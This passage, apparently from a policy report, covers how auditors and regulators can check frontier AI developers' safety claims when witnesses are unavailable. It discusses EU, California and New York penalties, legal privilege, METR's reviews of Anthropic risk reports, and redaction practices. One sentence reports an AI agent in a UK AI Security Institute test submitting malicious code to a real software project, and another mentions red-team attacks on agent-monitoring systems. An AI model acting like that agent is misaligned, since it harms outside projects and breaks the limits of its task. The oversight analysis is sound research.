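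Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* draws the same contrast between interviews for systems and written requests for models. Officials inspecting a developer's chatbot might therefore be able to interview an engineer whom they could not interview through a request about its model. Article 75a lets officials use what they collect for any purpose of the Act, but no other, so they might also be able to use answers about a chatbot in a case about the model, though this is untested. The procedural rules for AI systems were still in draft in November 2026, when the Future of Life Institute, in its *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026), asked for better protection for outsiders who give the Commission information. Many of the engineers an investigator would want to interview work in California, and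 inspections are confined to EU premises.

The AI Office sent its first requests for information to model makers in late August 2026. Mondaq dates them to 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. One set asked about safety, security, monitoring and independent outside evaluations, so developers may now have to account to a regulator for how they treat their evaluators. The Commission has not named the recipients.

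### The price of a false statement

| Law | What it penalises | Who pays | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force | Materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or about following the company's own safety framework | Large frontier developers | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | False or misleading statements by frontier developers | Large frontier developers | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
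| EU AI Act, models | Incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to a formal request | The model's developer | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act, AI systems | Incorrect, incomplete or misleading information to the authorities | The system's provider | €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide turnover |

SB 53's ban on false statements also covers a developer's claims about how it manages catastrophic risk. The ban is not limited to published documents, so a false attestation to an auditor could violate it, although no court appears to have decided this. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances are exempt. According to another California Legislature analysis, lawmakers cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

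New York also cut its maximum penalties tenfold, from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) lists the ban among the duties of all frontier developers, large or small. The governor signed the amended act in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, so the new auditors' first weeks at the leading companies will fall before it applies.

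Europe's penalties are far larger and easier to incur. A developer with €20 billion in annual turnover could face a fine of €600 million for a misleading answer about a model. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, negligence is enough, and omissions count as well as errors. The Commission has five years to impose the fine, and each formal step in its investigation restarts that period, up to ten years in total unless a court case extends it. It can also reopen a closed case that rested on misleading information. A company that answers falsely therefore risks a fine if an employee later leaves and reveals the truth.

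All four penalties fall on companies, so an employee may lose their job for refusing to draft a false answer and lose nothing for drafting it. Penalties can also lead companies to say less. The LessWrong post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* includes the objection that the ban gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk. The European approach partly avoids this problem because the Commission asks the questions and can fine companies for not answering.

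### What no order can obtain

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution allows a person to refuse to give testimony that could help convict them. Companies have no such right and must hand over their records, even if the records incriminate the employee who keeps them. A legal order can therefore force a company to hand over a signed checklist while the manager who signed it refuses to testify. A jury may hold that silence against a party in a civil case, but not against the defendant in a criminal trial.

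The government can overcome a witness's refusal to testify by granting immunity, which stops prosecutors from using the testimony or anything derived from it. Congress did this for Oliver North, a White House aide who testified on television in 1987 about secret arms sales to Iran. A jury convicted him of three crimes in 1989, but an appeals court set the convictions aside because his immunised testimony might have influenced the witnesses at his trial. Investigators may therefore have to choose between getting a witness's explanation and prosecuting that witness.

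EU law gives companies a little more protection. In competition cases, the Commission can demand facts and documents but cannot force a company to admit that it broke the law. Courts would probably apply the same principle to requests under the AI Act. A regulator could then ask when a test ran, but might not be allowed to ask the developer to concede that it had ignored the result.

Legal privilege protects confidential communications with a lawyer, but not the underlying facts. In *Upjohn v. United States* (1981), a drug company's lawyers had sent managers questionnaires about suspicious payments abroad and then interviewed staff. The Supreme Court ruled that the tax authorities could not simply demand the answers, but could question the same employees. The authorities had already interviewed about 25 of them. An auditor who cannot question employees does not have that option. If a developer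 has its lawyers run the interviews after an incident, auditors and courts may be unable to obtain the best early testimony.

The company can waive that privilege, but doing so for an auditor may also give people suing the company access to the notes. It is safer for staff outside the legal department to record the basic facts of each incident first, and for lawyers to give their advice separately.

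## How can a finding be tested without the witness, and how should the gap be reported?

An auditor who can get neither an interview nor a sworn answer can often test the claim itself by repeating the company's test, designing a new one, asking an outsider to confirm a fact, or checking whether later events fit the claim. These methods are listed roughly from strongest to weakest, because the auditor controls less of the evidence with each one. None of them can show what the missing witness was thinking, so the auditor also has to tell readers what remains unknown.

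### Repeating a test or designing a new one

At the imaginary developer, the auditor could rerun the dangerous-capability tests on the released model with the same questions, software and settings. Matching scores would show that the results the manager was supposed to read were accurate, but not that the manager had read them.

An AI model can respond differently to the same question each time, so two properly run tests seldom give exactly the same result. Suppose the company reported that the model completed a hacking task in 40 of 100 attempts, and the auditor gets 50 of 100. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. If each had made 1,000 attempts, with 400 and 500 successes, chance alone would almost never produce so large a gap. Auditors should decide how many attempts to make, and what gap would count as a contradiction, before they see any results.

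Re-performing a test requires the same model, which the investigators of the Hugging Face attack could not use. An audit contract could require the developer to keep a copy of every released model and the software used to test it.

Repeating a test repeats its flaws. If the company's set-up lacked a tool that a real attacker would have, both runs would understate the danger. Auditors can avoid this by designing their own tests, but a company that learns the questions in advance could train its model to pass. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which, according to three Google DeepMind researchers, "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". The researchers expect this to matter most for cybersecurity tests and for tests by governments.

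Auditors can test a developer's controls as well as its models. They could submit a dummy model with a failing score and see whether anyone stops its release, much as METR staff attacked the systems that monitor AI agents at Anthropic and OpenAI. The test shows only how the control works that day, so the auditor would need a history of changes to the control to judge how it worked at an earlier release.

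### Asking someone outside the company

International Standard on Auditing 505 requires auditors who seek outside confirmation to choose whom to ask, send the request themselves and receive the reply directly. An AI developer's cloud provider could confirm how much computing power the developer used on the day of a test. A business customer could confirm when the developer warned it about a weakness in a new model.

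An outsider's reply covers only what the outsider could see. In July 2026, an AI agent in a UK AI Security Institute test submitted malicious code to a real software project. According to MINT Research's *AI Security and Loss of Control* (2026), the code-sharing platform GitHub confirmed that the activity broke its terms of service. GitHub was well placed to judge that, but not to judge what the institute's staff knew at the time.

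Auditors also have to word the request carefully. If they ask customers to reply only when a record is wrong, silence may mean that the customer agrees or that nobody opened the letter. Asking for a reply either way gives better evidence. If the company forbids contact with an outsider, the standard requires auditors to ask why, look for other evidence, and inform the board if the refusal is unreasonable.

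### How outside evidence changed METR's judgment

In May 2026 METR assessed the argument in Anthropic's February risk report that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. The model did so well on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests that they no longer showed its limits, so the company relied mainly on a 16-person staff survey that METR had already questioned in March.

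METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) pointed out that the lowest available answer to the key question, whether the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher, was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Someone who put the chance at 1% would therefore have given the same answer as someone who put it at 45%.

Staff could see from the survey's title and opening line that their answers would help decide whether the model had crossed one of Anthropic's safety thresholds. The heading above the key question referred to abilities the company did not expect to see. METR thought this wording could lead people to play down the model's abilities. METR was less worried than in March about Anthropic's follow-up messages, because it had since seen summaries of them and had no reason to think they had strongly pressured anyone.

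Sixteen answers are also too few to rule out substantial disagreement. Even if Anthropic had picked 16 people at random and all had said no, up to about 17% of its staff could have disagreed, at the 95% confidence level.

METR found an error in the published result by asking written questions. Anthropic told METR that one of the five employees who had supposedly changed their answers had never directly answered the question again. METR treated this as a significant issue in its original review, because Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no.

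Staff may be poor judges of such questions even when the survey is well written. In a METR trial published in 2025, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but the tools had made them 19% slower. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported that employees answering informal polls in October estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR gave these polls very little weight because people answered with little effort and one person's gains do not carry over to the whole company.

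METR also found a gap in Anthropic's argument, one that no witness could have filled. Anthropic tried to rule out full automation of research, but AI could speed up research enormously without it, for example by running every experiment while people chose the direction.

METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low based on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone. Anthropic's private answers, which included examples of the model's mistakes, made METR less worried but didn't settle the question. METR then relied on its own measurements of the tasks Opus 4.6 could complete, early results from a benchmark called MirrorCode, and months of public use without a credible report that the model had automated much of any risky scientific field. METR concluded that the risk was very low, but that Anthropic's report had not established this.

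The lack of reports is informative because many people were using the model, and someone who had automated a field of science would probably have attracted attention. But such evidence comes too late to inform the decision to release. Even if later events show that a model was safe, the company may have had poor grounds for thinking so at release.

Later evidence can make a finding outdated even if it was sound when the auditor made it. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi reports that Anthropic estimated the speed-up in its progress at 1.5 or more in its document on Opus 5.5 and at about 1.7 in its document on Haiku 5.5, and that METR's figure rose to 1.9 once it included newer, unreleased models. These estimates appeared within about six weeks of one another. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to list the assumptions they depend on and to lapse when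 any of those assumptions no longer holds.

METR recommended that future surveys include an option such as "very unlikely" (a chance below 1%) or let people enter any percentage. It also recommended more respondents, neutral wording, and clear reporting of how long each person had used the model and with what access. Anthropic could supplement surveys with measurements that might show a speed-up earlier, such as its research spending and how efficiently its training methods use computing power.

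### Choosing the opinion

Financial auditors have standard wording for evidence they could not get. Under International Standard on Auditing 705, an auditor who cannot carry out one procedure does not have a scope limitation if another procedure supplies enough evidence. The weak survey therefore did not prevent METR from reaching a conclusion about risk. If no other procedure fills the gap, the auditor has to judge how far its effects could spread.

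| | Material, but confined to part of the accounts | Material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor has evidence that the accounts are wrong | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
| The auditor could not get enough evidence | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer of opinion |

A qualified opinion accepts the accounts "except for" a stated matter, and an adverse opinion rejects them. A disclaimer means the auditor has no opinion, so readers should not treat it as a mild accusation. At an AI developer, one missing interview about one release would usually be a confined problem, while barring the auditor from everyone who handles releases would be a pervasive one.

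ISA 705 requires more of the auditor when managers refuse to provide records than when records are lost, for example in a fire. If managers refuse, the auditor must ask them to lift the restriction and, if they won't, must tell the board. If the missing evidence could have pervasive effects, the auditor must resign where practicable or disclaim an opinion. Under the PCAOB's equivalent standard, AS 3105, the auditor should disclaim an opinion in most cases where the company itself imposes a significant restriction.

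Under AS 3105, auditors who disclaim an opinion also should not list the procedures they performed, because the list could overshadow the disclaimer. AI auditors should be wary of the same effect, since thirty pages on model tests could easily distract readers from a one-sentence disclosure that nobody who approved the release was available.

An audit of an AI developer usually covers several claims, and the auditor can give a separate conclusion on each. METR agreed with four of the five claims it assessed in its May review, but was uncertain whether being unable to fully automate research was enough to make the risk low.

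### Describing the gap

Under GAO's Yellow Book, auditors should report significant limits on their work, including denied or long-delayed access to records or people. A useful description of a limit covers what the auditor asked for, who refused and why, what the auditor did instead, and which conclusion the gap affects.

METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic shows how hard it is to report a gap that is itself confidential. In a passage that thezvi quotes, METR disclosed that its interviews had excluded particularly sensitive topics and that Anthropic had withheld a few pieces of relevant information. Readers can't tell whether the gaps concerned computing power, training methods or something else, though naming the general subject would often reveal no secret.

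Auditors should also disclose their own limits. In May, METR said it had not deeply investigated whether AI research is a good early indicator for other dangerous fields, because it lacked expertise in subjects such as biological weapons.

### When silence counts against a company

An adverse inference goes further than a disclaimer, because the auditor treats the refusal as evidence that the answer would have been bad. English courts allow this with care. In *Wisniewski* (1998), the Court of Appeal held that there must already be some evidence on the point, and that a credible explanation for a witness's absence can weaken or remove the inference. In *Royal Mail v Efobi* (2021), the Supreme Court judge George Leggatt called the question a matter of common sense. He would consider whether the witness was available, what they could have been expected to say, what other evidence there was,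 and how much the point mattered.

The main objection to treating silence as evidence is that it can have innocent causes. A company's lawyers may tell it to refuse all interviews during a lawsuit, regardless of what staff would have said. A former employee may be ill, bitter, or bound by a new employer's rules. A company's refusal is informative only if a company with nothing to hide would have been less likely to refuse than one with something to hide.

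An auditor's inference against a company is therefore fairest when the company controls the witness, gives no good reason for the witness's absence, and has turned down reasonable alternatives, such as an interview with a lawyer present. If the imaginary developer released its departed manager from confidentiality and the manager still stayed silent, the auditor should not hold that against the developer. If the developer refused to release the manager even for questions about the sign-off, the auditor would have better grounds for suspicion.

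Even then, the auditor should apply the inference only to the point in question and tell the company beforehand. Usually it is enough to report the refusal and give no assurance on that point. The Pentagon's inspector general reported that Hegseth had declined an interview about his Signal messages, but left open whether he had declassified the details.

### The right to reply

People facing criticism should be able to answer it before publication, particularly if the auditor has never met them. Under Britain's Inquiry Rules 2006, a public inquiry cannot publish a significant criticism of someone without first sending a warning letter and giving that person a reasonable chance to respond. Under the Yellow Book, auditors should seek the organisation's views and include them in the report. If the organisation doesn't respond in time, the auditors can publish anyway and note that it sent no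 comments.

For its May review, METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft on 14 April. In response, Anthropic planned corrections, including one to the miscounted survey answer. As in March, METR published two versions of its review, so readers could see both the criticism and the response.

An auditor can let a company reply to a report without letting it edit the report. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have structured opportunities to correct factual errors without undue influence over the conclusions. By contrast, Reuters reported in October 2026 that METR and Redwood Research had adjusted the structure, emphasis and tone of their Hugging Face report in response to OpenAI's comments. Some of those changes may have made the report fairer or clearer, but readers cannot tell which. If a company objects to the emphasis, the auditor can print the objection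 next to the finding.

### Who decides what the public reads

In September 2026, Amodei pledged to embed evaluators at Anthropic and let them publish without the company's editorial control. According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), he added that Anthropic could remove sensitive information, but could not remove findings just because they were unfavourable. OpenAI promised "editorial independence" a few days later.

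The companies were less generous in contract negotiations. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. Proposals for keeping secrets from rivals included having company staff watch evaluators as they worked and barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. By 8 October, Anthropic's position appeared to have softened with some evaluators.

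Anthropic told Reuters it would be inaccurate to say that it sought significant control in all its discussions. Evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and what they published. For new firms, it kept the right to comment on reports and approve them. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text, but would redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

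In an open letter in September, evaluators had set out their minimum conditions, which were independent control of findings, broad access to the companies, and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers signed the letter, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. The companies' public statements nearly met the first condition, but Anthropic's right to approve new evaluators' reports conflicts with it. Anthropic could redact any secret that an unproven evaluator might well leak by mistake, without needing to approve the rest of the report.

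Under the terms announced on 15 October, METR's embedded staff do not need Anthropic's approval to publish. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, the company can demand cuts only in narrow categories fixed in advance. If METR thinks the cuts are excessive, it can say so publicly without revealing what was cut. In May, Anthropic had the power to veto METR's whole review, but it did not use it and made no redactions.

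METR's heavily redacted November assessment did not test these terms. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted by ETV Bharat, said the work had begun well before the embedded evaluations and was separate from them. Under the older arrangement, Anthropic could redact anything. The new categories should prevent arbitrary redactions, but they could still cover much of what was redacted in November if they include details of training and computing power.

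MINT Research reports that an Illinois law signed in July 2026 will require frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries from 2028. WilmerHale's review of OpenAI showed that a summary can leave out which witnesses disagreed and why, so the usefulness of these summaries will depend largely on how detailed they have to be.

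### What a redaction statement tells readers

| METR's work | What METR told readers about missing material | What readers can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025, sabotage risk | The cuts were "justified on balance" and accurately marked | An outsider saw the full text and accepted the cuts |
| March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 | It accepted all five cuts, with a reservation about one | The same, and where the outsider partly disagreed |
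| May 2026, automated research | Nobody redacted the review; METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have published more of its private evidence | The review is complete, but much of the evidence behind it is still private |
| Hugging Face investigation | OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where noted | METR considers the unmarked cuts minor |
| November 2026, research acceleration | Anthropic removed most of the most informative evidence | The conclusions rest heavily on METR's judgement |

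A statement about text cut from a report is most informative when the reviewer explains whether they saw the text, whether the conclusions depend on it, and whether they agreed with the cut. METR (2025) covered all of these for Anthropic's first sabotage report. A reviewer's statement that nothing important is missing is more convincing if the reviewer was free to say the opposite. METR's blunt account of the November cuts therefore makes its milder statements about other reviews easier to believe.

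Auditors should describe the evidence they used but could not publish, even if their report has no redactions, because a count of redactions alone would mislead. The May review had none, yet it drew on survey questions, internal monitoring results and other material the public has never seen.

### Three findings on one sign-off

The imaginary developer stated publicly that a named manager completed the safety sign-off before a release. If the auditor has only the checklist, the finding could read:

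> The company gave the auditor a checklist with every box ticked, the manager's signature, and a date one day before the release. The auditor could not determine when the checklist was filled in or whether the manager read the test results. The manager has left the company and did not answer two letters. The auditor therefore gives no opinion on whether the sign-off took place.

This version may describe the form but may not claim that the company followed its framework, since a similar form could exist even if no review took place. The auditor should also avoid phrases such as "found no evidence of a breach", which the company could quote as approval, much as Wirecard did with KPMG's report. In an audit of the whole framework, this disclaimer could become a single exception in a qualified opinion if the auditor had good evidence for everything else.

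Now suppose that an outside firm also holds a log of the approval:

> The day before the release, someone using the manager's account opened the test results and approved the release 50 minutes later. The auditor obtained the log directly from the outside firm that holds it and confirmed by testing that the company cannot change the entries. The auditor could not question the manager and does not know how closely they read the results, what result would have made them refuse, or whether anyone pressed them to approve. Except for these matters, the evidence supports the company's statement that the sign-off came before the release.

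The auditor may now state when the approval happened with much more confidence than the checklist alone would allow, but may not claim that the review was thorough or that the manager would have stopped a dangerous model. If the log contained no approval before the release and the outside firm could show that the log was complete, the auditor would have good evidence that the company's claim was false and could give an adverse opinion.

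Finally, suppose that the manager still declines an interview but sends a sworn statement:

> The log shows an approval from the manager's account the day before the release, 50 minutes after someone using that account opened the test results. The manager has sworn that they read the full results, that they would have refused the release if the model had completed more than a fifth of the hacking tasks, and that nobody pressed them to approve it. The times the manager gave match the log. The auditor could not ask follow-up questions, and has only the manager's word for the refusal threshold and the absence of pressure. The evidence supports the company's statement that the manager reviewed the results and signed off before the release.

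The auditor may now conclude that the manager reviewed the results, because the statement and the log agree. The auditor must still report the threshold and the absence of pressure as the manager's claims. Auditors may not claim that the test results were correct unless they have repeated the tests, or call the statement sworn if it was only a signed letter. In a private audit, the auditor should add to the finding that the perjury law may not apply.

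If the log showed that the results had been open for only two minutes, the auditor would have to ask the manager for an explanation before publishing, then print the two-minute figure and any reply beside the sworn statement.
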